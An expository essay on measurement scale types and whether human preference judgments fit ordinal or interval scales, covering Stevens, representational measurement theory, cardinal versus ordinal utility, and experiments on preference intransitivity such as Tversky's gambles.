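# Measurement scales for human preferences, and whether people's comparisons fit them

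## The four scale types and what each permits

A measurement scale is a rule for assigning numbers to things. The same number can carry very different amounts of information. The 7 on a footballer's shirt only identifies the player, while 7 kilograms is more than 6 and exactly half of 14. Statisticians usually sort scales into four types, nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio, according to how much of ordinary arithmetic corresponds to something about the things themselves. Preferences are hard to classify this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person holds one thing to be better than another, and no instrument measures that. Yet economists, survey researchers and the developers who train AI systems on people's judgments all turn preferences into numbers, which they then average, subtract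 and correlate. Whether the results mean anything depends on the scale type.

The fourfold classification came out of a dispute over whether sensations can be measured. In 1860 the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner claimed to measure the intensity of sensations by counting just noticeable differences between stimuli, which he assumed were equal steps in sensation. The physicist Norman Campbell was among those who objected. Adding lengths or weights corresponds to a physical operation, such as laying two rods end to end or putting two weights in one pan, but nobody can join two sensations of loudness into a larger one. Experimenters had shown that people can put sensations in a consistent order, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Campbell held that order alone did not justify talk of sums and ratios.

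In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee representing psychology and the mathematical and physical sciences to decide whether human sensation is measurable. Its 19 members still disagreed by the final report of 1940, mainly about what "measurement" means. One of them held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of a stimulus was "in fact meaningless" until someone explained what adding sensations would involve.

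### Stevens's answer

The psychologist S. S. Stevens had a stake in the matter because he had helped create the committee's test case, the sone scale of loudness. His reply, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), defined measurement broadly as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Almost any consistent numbering meets this definition. Stevens also had a precise test for which kind of measurement a given rule produces.

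Two numbers can be the same or different, and one can be larger than the other. Pairs of numbers can also have equal differences (8 − 6 = 4 − 2) or equal ratios (8/4 = 6/3). Anyone measuring something has to find out which of these relations match an operation they can carry out on the things being measured. The operations are cumulative, so a scale on which equal differences are meaningful also requires ways to tell greater from less and same from different.

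The operations also determine which changes to the numbers are allowed. An admissible transformation changes all the numbers on a scale but preserves everything they represent, as converting lengths from inches to centimetres does. Stevens defined each scale type by its admissible transformations, and he permitted a statistic only if it is invariant under them. The table shows his scheme, with an example about preferences added for each type. Each row also includes the operations and statistics of the rows above it.

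| Scale type | What the measurer must be able to determine | Admissible transformation | Statistics added | Example about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are the same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | number of cases, mode, contingency correlation | a code number for the dish each guest ordered |
| Ordinal | which of two things is greater | any increasing function | median, percentiles | a guest's first, second and third choice of restaurant |
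| Interval | whether two differences are equal | *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive | mean, standard deviation, product-moment correlation | scores on which the step from going hungry to ice cream is four times the step from ice cream to cake |
| Ratio | whether two ratios are equal | *ax*, with *a* positive | coefficient of variation | strengths of preference, with zero for indifference |

If a restaurant codes soup as 1, fish as 2 and pasta as 3, it can swap the codes and still find out which dish sold best, but an average order of 2.1 would be meaningless. Stevens conceded that many people would refuse to call this measurement, and he saw no point in arguing with them.

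A guest's order of preference among three restaurants is just as well expressed by 3, 2, 1 as by 100, 7, 2. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists use widely and effectively are of this ordinal type, and that in strict propriety nobody should compute means or standard deviations from them. He did not want to outlaw the practice, because it often led to fruitful results. His warning was that such means are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal, which is exactly what an ordinal scale leaves unknown. (He put rank-order correlation in the interval row as well, on the ground that it treats successive ranks as equally spaced.)

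Temperature is the usual example of an interval scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, so 30 and 60 degrees become 86 and 140, and the second is no longer twice the first. The conversion does preserve comparisons of differences. A ratio scale also needs a zero that stands for none of the quantity. Stevens pointed out that calendar dates form an interval scale, while periods of time, which are differences between dates, form a ratio scale, so one period can be double another. Likewise, if a person's scores for a set of options form an interval scale, the differences between those scores form a ratio scale with its zero at indifference, and it makes sense to call one strength of preference double another.

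When a scale's type is in doubt, Stevens suggested transforming the numbers and checking whether they still serve all their original purposes. If they do after a constant is added, the scale is not a ratio scale. If they do after the values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale either. If they do after any two values are swapped, the scale is nominal.

### Three guests and two restaurants

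This example shows what goes wrong when a calculation uses arithmetic that the scale doesn't permit. Three guests grade two restaurants from 1 to 5. Restaurant X gets 1, 5 and 5, and restaurant Y gets 4, 4 and 4. The mean is 11/3, or about 3.67, for X and 4 for Y, so Y ranks higher.

If the grades are ordinal, only their order matters, so the top grade could be relabelled from 5 to 10. X would then have 1, 10 and 10, with a mean of 7, while Y's mean would still be 4. X would now have the higher mean instead of Y, although no guest has changed her mind. X has the higher median under both sets of labels, by 5 to 4 under the old and 10 to 4 under the new.

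Restaurant X scores three points lower than Y with the first guest and one point higher with each of the others. The ranking by mean is fragile because raising the label of the top grade increases X's two small gains without changing its one large loss. At any label above 5.5, X has the higher mean. The result therefore depends on how large the gap between "4" and "5" is relative to the gap between "1" and "4", and the guests gave no information about that. If the grades formed an interval scale, the only permitted changes would have the form *ax* + *b*, which change both means in the same way. For example, doubling every grade and adding 3 leaves Y ahead, 11 to about 10.33.

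Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, states the principle more carefully than Stevens did. Even converting inches to centimetres changes the value of a mean, so the test should apply to statements about the mean. Following earlier work by Adams and colleagues, Hand calls a statement empirically meaningful on a given scale if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true. "The mean of X is higher than the mean of Y" is meaningful on an interval scale but generally not on an ordinal one. "The mean of X is twice the mean of Y" is not meaningful even on an interval scale.

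The phrase "in general" matters because some ordinal data do settle the comparison. If X had received 2, 5 and 5 and Y had received 1, 4 and 4, each of X's grades, taken in order, would be higher than Y's, and no increasing relabelling could put Y ahead. Comparisons of medians can also depend on the labels. With four guests, the median is usually the average of the two middle grades, so grades of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a median of 3, which is lower than the median of four 4s. Changing the top label from 5 to 10 raises that median to 5.5, which is higher. Stevens had a similar worry about percentiles that analysts compute by interpolating between grades.

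### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists distinguish order from distance with the terms ordinal and cardinal utility. A utility is a number assigned to an option to represent someone's preferences. Utility is ordinal if the numbers represent only order, so *u*(A) is greater than *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B, and any increasing function of *u* would work equally well. It is cardinal if the numbers represent at least the relative size of differences, so the only permitted transformations are *ax* + *b* with *a* positive (or, on a ratio scale, *ax*).

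Economists before the twentieth century largely thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure that quantity and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1934, John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen proposed dropping cardinal utility altogether. In *Measuring Utility*, a history of the subject, Moscati argues that the early economists were not cardinalists in the present sense, so the change was more complicated than a retreat from cardinal to ordinal utility. They took measuring to mean finding a unit and counting how many units an object contains, which is a ratio-scale standard. The present sense of cardinal utility took shape between 1910 and 1945, while ordinal utility was prevailing. Economists adopted the broader idea of measurement, in which a scale doesn't need such a unit, only in the 1950s.

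Interval scales came back because of a way to derive them from plain comparisons. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. If a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls this function "unique up to positive affine transformation", which is the *ax* + *b* transformation that interval scales permit.

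A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *categorial preferences and utility functions*, has a handy example with three outcomes: chocolate cake, ice cream and going hungry. Suppose that cake is 1.25 times as much better than going hungry as ice cream is. Utilities of 10 for cake, 8 for ice cream and 0 for going hungry represent this:

(*u*(cake) − *u*(hungry)) / (*u*(ice cream) − *u*(hungry)) = (10 − 0) / (8 − 0) = 1.25

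Suppose a person's utilities for cake, ice cream and hunger are 10, 8 and 0. Doubling them and adding 30 gives 50, 46 and 30. The difference between cake and hunger is still 1.25 times the difference between ice cream and hunger (20/16), but the ratio of cake to ice cream drops from 1.25 to about 1.09. Squaring the original numbers keeps their order but changes the ratio of differences to 100/64, or about 1.56. An experimenter can find the 1.25 without asking how much better anything is, by looking for the gamble between cake and hunger that the person finds exactly as good as ice cream for certain. With these utilities, the gamble has an 80 per cent chance of cake, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the ratio of differences is 1/0.8 = 1.25.

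The post adds that this works for a rational agent but "not necessarily" for a human. The older concept of utility was supposed to be a quantity of pleasure from which preferences followed, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and constructed numbers to fit them. The 1.25 therefore summarizes choices among gambles, and we would need a further argument to read it as a comparison of how strongly someone likes cake and ice cream.

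### The attribute, the judgment and the number

A guest who likes a restaurant ticks "excellent" on a card, and an analyst records the tick as a 5. How much she likes the restaurant is the attribute, her tick is the judgment, and the 5 is the number the analyst assigns. Much confusion about scale types comes from failing to distinguish these three. Changing the 5 to a 10 would change only the number, not her liking or her tick.

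A number can also belong to one scale type as a measure of one thing and to another as a measure of something else. In Hand's example, the amount of food an animal eats is on a ratio scale as an amount of food, but it is at best ordinal as a measure of hunger, because its logarithm would measure hunger equally well. The same applies to money as a measure of desire. In an example from the Mises Institute's *III. Utility Theory*, someone would pay $10,000 for a Rembrandt, $8,000 for a Holbein and $20 for a Munnings. The first sum is 500 times the last, but this does not mean the buyer's desire for the Rembrandt is 500 times as strong, and the text treats only the ranks as observed.

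Theories of measurement also disagree about how a number relates to the attribute it measures. On the representational theory, as Hand explains it, numbers may represent only relations that people have observed, and a score on a preference scale is ordinal. A classical theorist may hold that the score measures a real quantity of preference, but poorly and perhaps nonlinearly. For an operationalist, "preference" is the number that the procedure yields, and averaging such numbers is legitimate. Hand defends the operationalist view where everyone follows the same convention and the scores predict something useful. That defence works for forecasting a restaurant guide's future grades, but it does not help someone who wants to know which restaurant the guests like better, since relabelling the top grade still reverses the answer.

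People can judge options by ranking or rating them. Ranking means putting the options in order, so it has the same comparative form as a preference. Rating means giving each option its own number or grade, which is closer to calling a single thing good. Each method leaves out information the other can provide. Ratings yield an order, but with ties, so a guest who gives two restaurants a 5 hasn't shown which she prefers. A ranking would break the tie, but it wouldn't show whether her first choice was superb or merely the least bad. Using numbers also doesn't make a rating an interval measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people state their agreement with a sentence on a scale from 1 to 7, there is no reason to assume that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7.

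The two forms can even measure different things about the same dinner. If the same three guests graded both restaurants, and their grades are listed in the same order, then two guests put X above Y and one put Y above X. That count depends only on how each guest ranked the two restaurants, so it holds even if each guest uses the grades differently. Comparing medians also requires assuming that a 4 means the same thing to every guest.

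Stevens classed the sone scale of loudness as a ratio scale because observers in the laboratory had listened to pairs of tones and judged the ratio of one to the other. A preference scale also needs an operation, whether that is telling better from worse, matching two differences or matching two ratios. The type of scale depends on which of these operations people can perform on their own preferences.

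## What judgments must satisfy before a scale applies

If a restaurant asks a guest how much better the fish was than the soup, it can probably turn her answer into a number. But her answers form an interval scale only if they fit together the way differences between numbers do. The representational theory of measurement, which behavioural scientists and mathematicians developed from about 1950, sets out the conditions a person's judgments must meet to fit together in this way. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a standard account of the theory in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971).

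The theory begins with some objects and the relations an observer has recorded among them, such as which of two dishes a guest prefers. In 1963 Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes, in *Basic Measurement Theory*, named two fundamental problems. The representation problem is to find conditions under which numbers exist whose relations match the recorded ones. The uniqueness problem is to work out how all the matching sets of numbers relate to one another, which gives the scale type. Stevens had simply listed the admissible transformations for each type, whereas a representational theorist has to prove them from the conditions.

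### Order

Write *a* ≿ *b* when a person finds *a* at least as good as *b*. An ordinal scale requires two conditions:

- **Transitivity:** if *a* ≿ *b* and *b* ≿ *c*, then *a* ≿ *c*.
- **Completeness:** for any *a* and *b*, either *a* ≿ *b* or *b* ≿ *a*, or both.

If both *a* ≿ *b* and *b* ≿ *a* hold, she is indifferent, written *a* ~ *b*. If only *a* ≿ *b* holds, she prefers *a*. For a finite set of options, the two conditions guarantee that there is a utility *u* with

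*u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*) if and only if *a* ≿ *b*.

To prove this, we can set *u*(*a*) to the number of options that *a* is at least as good as, including *a* itself. If *a* ≿ *b*, then by transitivity *a* is at least as good as every option that *b* is at least as good as, so *u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*). If she prefers *a* to *b*, then *a*'s count also includes *a* itself, which *b*'s count does not, so *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*). The uniqueness result is that a function represents the same preferences if and only if it is a strictly increasing function of *u*.

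An infinite set of options must also contain a finite or countable subset that is dense in the order, as the fractions are among the real numbers (Luce and Narens, 1981). Someone might always prefer the safer of two cars and look at comfort only when they are equally safe. If safety and comfort both vary continuously, her preferences are transitive and complete, but no utility represents them. Each level of safety would need its own interval on the number line, and there are uncountably many levels but only countably many intervals can fit without overlapping.

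A single cycle of preferences rules out an ordinal scale. If a guest prefers soup to pasta, pasta to fish and fish to soup, then *u*(soup) would have to be greater than itself. Completeness also fails when someone cannot compare two job offers and doesn't regard them as equally good, which leaves no judgment for numbers to represent.

### Differences

For an interval scale the person must also compare steps between options. Let (*a*, *b*) stand for the step from *b* up to *a*. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the aim as finding numbers such that

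(*a*, *b*) ≿ (*c*, *d*) if and only if *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*).

The conditions in *Foundations of Measurement* are, in outline:

- **Order of steps:** the comparisons between steps are themselves transitive and complete.
- **Reversal:** if (*a*, *b*) ≿ (*c*, *d*), then (*d*, *c*) ≿ (*b*, *a*).
- **Adding steps:** if (*a*, *b*) ≿ (*a′*, *b′*) and (*b*, *c*) ≿ (*b′*, *c′*), then (*a*, *c*) ≿ (*a′*, *c′*).
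- **Solvability:** if one upward step is at least as large as another, some option marks off exactly the smaller step inside the larger one, starting from either end.
- **The Archimedean condition:** a series of equal upward steps that stays within fixed limits must come to an end.

Solvability and the Archimedean condition let a measurer build something like a ruler. The measurer picks a small step, finds a series of options spaced one step apart, and counts how many steps fit between any two options. Smaller steps give finer readings. By the uniqueness theorem, the result is an interval scale, meaning that if *u* represents the judgments, the other utilities that do so are exactly those of the form *ru* + *s*, with *r* positive.

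A few answers can refute any of the first three conditions. Solvability and the Archimedean condition are harder to check because they concern options that people may never have been offered. Luce and Suppes say that the Archimedean condition for lengths and weights cannot be tested directly.

Additive conjoint measurement also yields intervals, but without asking anyone to compare steps. It uses ordinary preferences between options with two attributes. Gérard Debreu developed it in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey did so independently in 1964. Suppose a guest is indifferent between a good restaurant 20 minutes away and a plain one 10 minutes away, and also between an excellent restaurant 20 minutes away and a good one 10 minutes away. Each improvement in the food makes up for the same extra ten minutes, so the step from plain to good equals the step from good to excellent.

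This inference works only if food and distance contribute separately to her preference. Her ranking of the kitchens must not depend on how far away they are, and her indifferences (written ~) must satisfy the Thomsen condition. For food *a*, *b*, *c* and distances *x*, *y*, *z*, if (*a*, *z*) ~ (*c*, *y*) and (*c*, *x*) ~ (*b*, *z*), then (*a*, *x*) ~ (*b*, *y*). This is like adding two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides. If the supply of options is also rich enough and an Archimedean condition holds, these requirements yield interval scales for food and for distance.

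### Four options

Real menus offer only a few options. Suppose a person prefers chocolate cake to ice cream, ice cream to dry toast, and toast to going hungry. The zero and the unit of an interval scale are arbitrary, so we can set hunger at 0 and cake at 100. Her order then places ice cream and toast between 0 and 100, with ice cream higher.

She now judges that going from hunger to toast is a bigger improvement than going from toast to ice cream, which is a bigger improvement than going from ice cream to cake. The three steps add up to 100, so the largest must be more than a third of that and the smallest less than a third. She also judges that going from toast to cake is a bigger improvement than going from hunger to toast, so toast must be below the halfway mark.

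| Judgments so far | Ice cream | Toast |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | between toast and 100 | between 0 and ice cream |
| Each step up is smaller than the one below it | between 66.7 and 100 | between 33.3 and 100, below ice cream |
| Toast to cake also exceeds hunger to toast | between 66.7 and 100 | between 33.3 and 50 |

On a graph with the two unknown numbers as its axes, the possible pairs now fill one twenty-fourth of the area that her order alone allowed. Her answers and the condition on adding steps also commit her to judging the improvement from hunger to ice cream to be bigger than the one from toast to cake. If she denies this, no numbers fit her judgments.

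If she is consistent, her answers already settle every other comparison between steps among these four options, so asking her to make more of these comparisons will not narrow the numbers further. But 100, 80, 45 and 0 fit all her answers, and so do 100, 95, 48 and 0. The step from ice cream to cake is 20 in the first set and 5 in the second. No change of unit and zero turns one set into the other, so her answers give more than the order of the options but do not determine an interval scale.

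Judgments that some steps are equal narrow the possible numberings further. Another person might find the step from toast to ice cream equal to the one from ice cream to cake, and the step from hunger to toast equal to the one from toast to cake. With hunger at 0 and cake at 100, that fixes toast at 50 and ice cream at 75. *Unique finite difference measurement* (1988) studies when such equalities determine all the gaps in a finite ordered list. Without enough of them, as Luce and Suppes point out, the possible numberings of a finite set generally have no simple mathematical description, so they don't form one of Stevens's types.

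### Why the list of types is so short

A theorem by Louis Narens and T. M. Alper shows that certain structures on a continuum (an ordered set with no gaps, like the real number line) cannot have a scale type between interval and ordinal. This holds even though many families of transformations are larger than the *rx* + *s* of interval scales and smaller than the family of all increasing functions.

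The theorem classifies structures by their symmetries. A symmetry maps a structure onto itself and preserves all its relations, as sliding every point on an endless line three centimetres to the right preserves all distances. Luce and Narens (1987), in *Measurement Scales on the Continuum*, describe the symmetries with two numbers:

- *M* is the largest number of points that a symmetry can always carry to any other points in the same order.
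- *N* is the smallest number of points at which two symmetries must agree before they are bound to agree everywhere.

For an interval scale both numbers are 2. If *x* is below *y* and *v* is below *w*, exactly one transformation *rx* + *s* takes *x* to *v* and *y* to *w*, with *r* = (*w* − *v*)/(*y* − *x*) and *s* = *v* − *rx*. On a ratio scale only the unit can change, so its type is (1, 1). An ordinal scale has type (∞, ∞), because an increasing function can take any finite list of points to any targets in the same order, and its values between those points can still vary.

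The theorem assumes that *M* is at least 1 (homogeneity) and that *N* is finite. Only the types (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2) are then possible, so no scale can have more than two adjustable constants. A (1, 2) scale allows adding any constant but multiplying only by certain factors, such as powers of 2. According to Luce and Suppes, no such scale has yet played a role in scientific measurement. Narens proved the case in which *M* equals *N* in *On the Scales of Measurement*, and Alper completed the classification with help from an unpublished result by Andrew Gleason.

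Preferences may not meet the conditions for classifying scales by their symmetries. The classification requires a continuum. Luce and Suppes report a 1989 result by Cameron that nothing remotely similar holds for scales on the rational numbers. In a finite list of options, a symmetry of the order can only swap options that the person finds equally good, so symmetries can't distinguish one type of scale from another.

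Homogeneity is also demanding, because it requires that no option have properties that distinguish it from the others. A best possible outcome violates it, as does a natural zero, such as a status quo that separates gains from losses. Luce and Narens knew of no general way to demonstrate homogeneity by observation. The theorem helps explain why textbooks list so few scale types, but it doesn't imply that a guest's judgments of twenty restaurants fit one of them.

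### The critics and Stevens's rule

Stevens later wrote that the rule for assigning numbers "can be any consistent rule". Luce and other representational theorists objected that a rule must rest on an empirical law that observation could refute, such as the transitivity of a person's judgments. A restaurant could consistently score its dishes by the number of letters in their names, but we would learn nothing from the scores about anyone's taste. However, Stevens's ordinal scale also requires an operation for determining which of two things is greater, and counting letters doesn't do that for taste. The representational theorists added conditions for checking whether such an operation has succeeded.

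The psychologist Joel Michell criticizes psychologists for assuming that the attributes they study are quantities instead of testing whether they are. In the classical theory of measurement, which Hand takes from Michell, an attribute is quantitative only if its values have an order and an additive structure. Stevens went from people's judgments of loudness ratios to a ratio scale of loudness. Luce and Suppes report that Michell considers this step little more than a play on the word "ratio".

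The criticism seems right about the loudness scale as Stevens left it. Narens later derived testable predictions from Stevens's method, for instance that doubling a tone's loudness and then tripling it should lead to the same tone as tripling and then doubling. Experimenters confirmed that prediction but rejected a stronger one, that a single sixfold increase would also produce the same tone.

Michell's criticism does not undermine Stevens's rule about statistics, however, because the rule only limits what researchers may conclude. A researcher who follows it assumes less about quantity than one who averages ordinal scores.

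In 1953, Frederic Lord attacked the rule itself with a story about football shirts, retold in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993). A professor who sells shirt numbers is accused of selling the freshmen unusually low ones. The numbers only identify players, but a statistician adds them, squares them and takes their mean to test the accusation. When the professor protests, the statistician replies that "the numbers don't know where they came from".

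The test is legitimate, but Thomas (2019), in *Mathematization, Not Measurement*, replies that its conclusion is about the numbers, not the players. This reply also protects Stevens's rule. The freshmen were complaining about the size of the numbers on their shirts, which relabelling would change, so they were treating the numbers as more than labels. Thomas's other objection, that Lord treats the numbers as normally distributed, is weaker, because the statistician in Velleman and Wilkinson's version uses Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't need a normal distribution. Similarly, an analyst could use the mean of a website's star ratings to detect that someone had deleted the one-star reviews, but would need to know more about the scale to conclude from the mean that guests prefer one restaurant to another.

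Velleman and Wilkinson conclude more broadly that scale type depends on the question being asked. At a reception they describe, staff gave out consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door, and 126 won. One guest compared it with her own ticket, which treats the number as nominal, and then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a ratio measurement. One of the two authors held number 56 and realised that he had arrived too early to win, which treats the number as ordinal.

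A defender of Stevens can accept all of this. The scale type depends on which attribute the number measures, as with the amount of food an animal eats. We can read 126 as a place in the order of arrival or a count of arrivals only if we also know that the tickets ran in sequence from 1. Hand agrees that the exact question determines which invariances matter, but he thinks that defining the scale type by the question complicates matters needlessly. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves want analysts to check, after reaching a conclusion, whether the data could plausibly support the scale it requires. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether this check should come before the analysis and restrict it.

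Thomas would replace the four scale types. She advises researchers to match their data to a set of numbers with the same mathematical properties, such as ordinals, integers or real numbers, and to use only the operations defined for that set. Like the representational theorists, she wants evidence for the match, and she notes that survey researchers commonly assume attitudes lie on a continuum when it isn't clear that they are even ordered. But the number set alone doesn't determine the scale type. Celsius temperatures and lengths are both real numbers, but only lengths form a ratio scale. Stevens distinguishes the two by their admissible transformations.

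### Between ordinal and interval

Velleman and Wilkinson also raise an objection from Tukey that is harder to answer. If an instrument has small calibration errors that vary along its range, its readings do not strictly form an interval scale. The typology therefore classifies them as ordinal, which discards nearly all their information about distances.

*On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) argues that it is a mistake to treat every scale that isn't interval as merely ordinal. A researcher may know that a scale's steps are unequal but that none is three or more times as large as any other. This rules out relabellings that would break that limit, so more conclusions hold under all the relabellings that remain.

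Three guests' grades can illustrate the point. Restaurant Y gets 4, 4 and 4, and restaurant Z gets 1, 4 and 5, so Y has the higher mean, 4 to about 3.33. If only order counts, the top grade could just as well be 10, which would lift Z's mean to 5. Now let *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and *g*₄ be the sizes of the steps from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5, and assume they are the same for every guest. Y's total minus Z's total is

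*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ − *g*₄.

If every step is less than three times as large as any other, *g*₄ is less than three times the smallest of the other steps, and therefore less than their sum. Y then has the higher mean under every numbering within this limit, even though nobody knows the actual step sizes.

The same limit doesn't settle the earlier comparison between Y and restaurant X, which had grades of 1, 5 and 5. Y has the higher mean only if 2*g*₄ is less than *g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃. Steps of 1, 1, 1 and 2 stay within the limit but give X the higher mean, about 4.33. A limit on the steps would settle the comparison only if it kept every step below one and a half times any other.

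Knowing that no step is larger than the one below it would also be enough, because *g*₄ would then be at most as large as each of the other three, and Y would win. Larroulet Philippi calls a scale of this kind ordinal\*. Its admissible transformations are the increasing functions that never get steeper, and it supports some comparisons of means that an ordinal scale does not.

He adds that Narens's work suggests representation theorems may be impossible for scales between ordinal and interval, so he defines these scales by what researchers believe about the steps. This caution seems unnecessary for a finite set of options, since the judgments about cake, ice cream and toast produced such a scale.

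Larroulet Philippi goes further and doubts that many real scales are purely ordinal. A researcher could dismiss a difference between two means as no evidence at all only if they were sure that the scale's steps were wildly unequal, or if they could not rule out any degree of inequality. His main example is Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which textbooks treat as the model of an ordinal scale. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Friedrich Mohs believed that its steps were not very different in size, except for the last, from 9 to 10, and David Tabor's 1954 work largely supported this.

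Physicists can check the size of the steps on Mohs's scale because they can measure hardness in other ways, such as pressing a point into the mineral. Nobody has a comparable instrument for liking, so evidence about the size of the steps between a guest's grades has to come from her other judgments or choices, such as the comparison that put toast below the halfway mark between hunger and cake.

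## Whether people's preferences form an order

An ordinal scale requires transitive and complete preferences. Researchers have tested these conditions since the 1950s, often with gambles for small sums of money. The tests are difficult because the same person's choices vary. Someone may pick soup over pasta on Monday and pasta over soup on Tuesday, so a single cycle in her answers could be a slip.

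The psychologist Amos Tversky asked people the same question many times. He counted *x* as preferred to *y* if the probability of a person choosing *x* over *y*, written P(*x*, *y*), was more than one half. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, the condition that if P(*x*, *y*) and P(*y*, *z*) are both at least one half, so is P(*x*, *z*). Earlier experiments on preferences had found no significant violation of this condition, and Tversky set out to produce one in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969).

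### Tversky's gambles

The main experiment used five gambles, each of which paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, and neighbouring discs looked much alike. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference between neighbouring discs and take the larger prize, but to notice the big difference between *a* and *e* and take the better chance. Those choices must violate transitivity somewhere between *a* and *e*.

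Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between the two gambles in every pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles so the students would not remember their earlier answers. Each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. One of the six chose gamble *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85 per cent, but *a* over *e* only 15 per cent. Another participant said that he chose by the prize when two gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their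 own preferences satisfied it.

Tversky selected both the people and the gambles to find out whether reliable cycles could occur at all, not how common they were. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these five gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the steps in prize money from 25 cents to 10.

### How a majority produces a cycle

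Counting majorities can produce a cycle even when there is none in what is being counted. Suppose someone compares three flats on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | X | Y | Z |
| Size | Y | Z | X |
| Location | Z | X | Y |

Suppose flat X beats flat Y on rent and location, Y beats flat Z on rent and size, and Z beats X on size and location. Someone who compares two flats at a time and prefers the one that wins on more criteria will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each criterion alone puts the flats in order. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

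When people each have their own order of preference, their pooled choices can still form a cycle. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses an irregular pattern in the pooled snack choices of 31 people. Differences between people could explain the pattern if each person picked her preferred snack 87 per cent of the time.

One person's choices can also form a cycle if her ranking changes from day to day. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) tells a story about a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She always takes the one nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although each day she ranks the three places by distance.

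### Testing for a random order

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that a person has a complete, transitive order every time she chooses, but not always the same one. Such a random order needn't satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but it must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − P(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

Suppose someone chooses *x* over *y* 90 per cent of the time and *y* over *z* 90 per cent of the time. If her choices come from a mixture of orders, she must rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* at least 80 per cent of the time, and so must choose *x* over *z* at least that often. If she does so only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of orders can explain her choices, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

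Tversky's participant who chose *a* over *e* 15 per cent of the time violates the inequality. He chose *a* over *c* 70 per cent of the time and *c* over *e* 60 per cent, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is more than 1. But with only 20 choices per pair, chance could have produced this result. A joint test of all his choices gives a *p*-value of 0.34, so they are compatible with a random order. Only one of the eight participants violated the random-order model significantly. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's test of his own criterion used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of the violations he reported was significant under the right one.

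Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, 23 fitted a random order perfectly and only two violated it significantly, both from the same student.

These results don't establish that people have orders, because the model is easy to satisfy in some ways. Someone who tosses a coin for every choice satisfies it, and so does someone whose preferences run in a circle but who gives the opposite answer a third of the time, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out that random procedures for choosing can also produce few cycles, so the rarity of cycles doesn't prove that people hold fixed transitive preferences.

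The number of cycles doesn't measure how far someone is from having an order. Reversing one pair in a ranking of 102 options creates one cycle if the two options are two places apart, but 100 if they are at opposite ends. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) proposes reporting an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking derived from pairwise choices. This ratio can help detect a problem, but it can't distinguish a person whose preferences change from one with a true cycle. In the 18-student experiment, 12 data sets were compatible with a random order even though they had more cycles than one of the two that significantly violated it.

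### Newer evidence of true cycles

When people compare a few options directly, most of their answers are transitive. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 69 of 76 people made no cycle in any group of pairwise choices between budgets. One of the few cycles was among the budget divisions 42–32–26, 25–50–25 and 25–32–43. But only 26 people kept the same order when the experimenters changed how far apart the budgets were.

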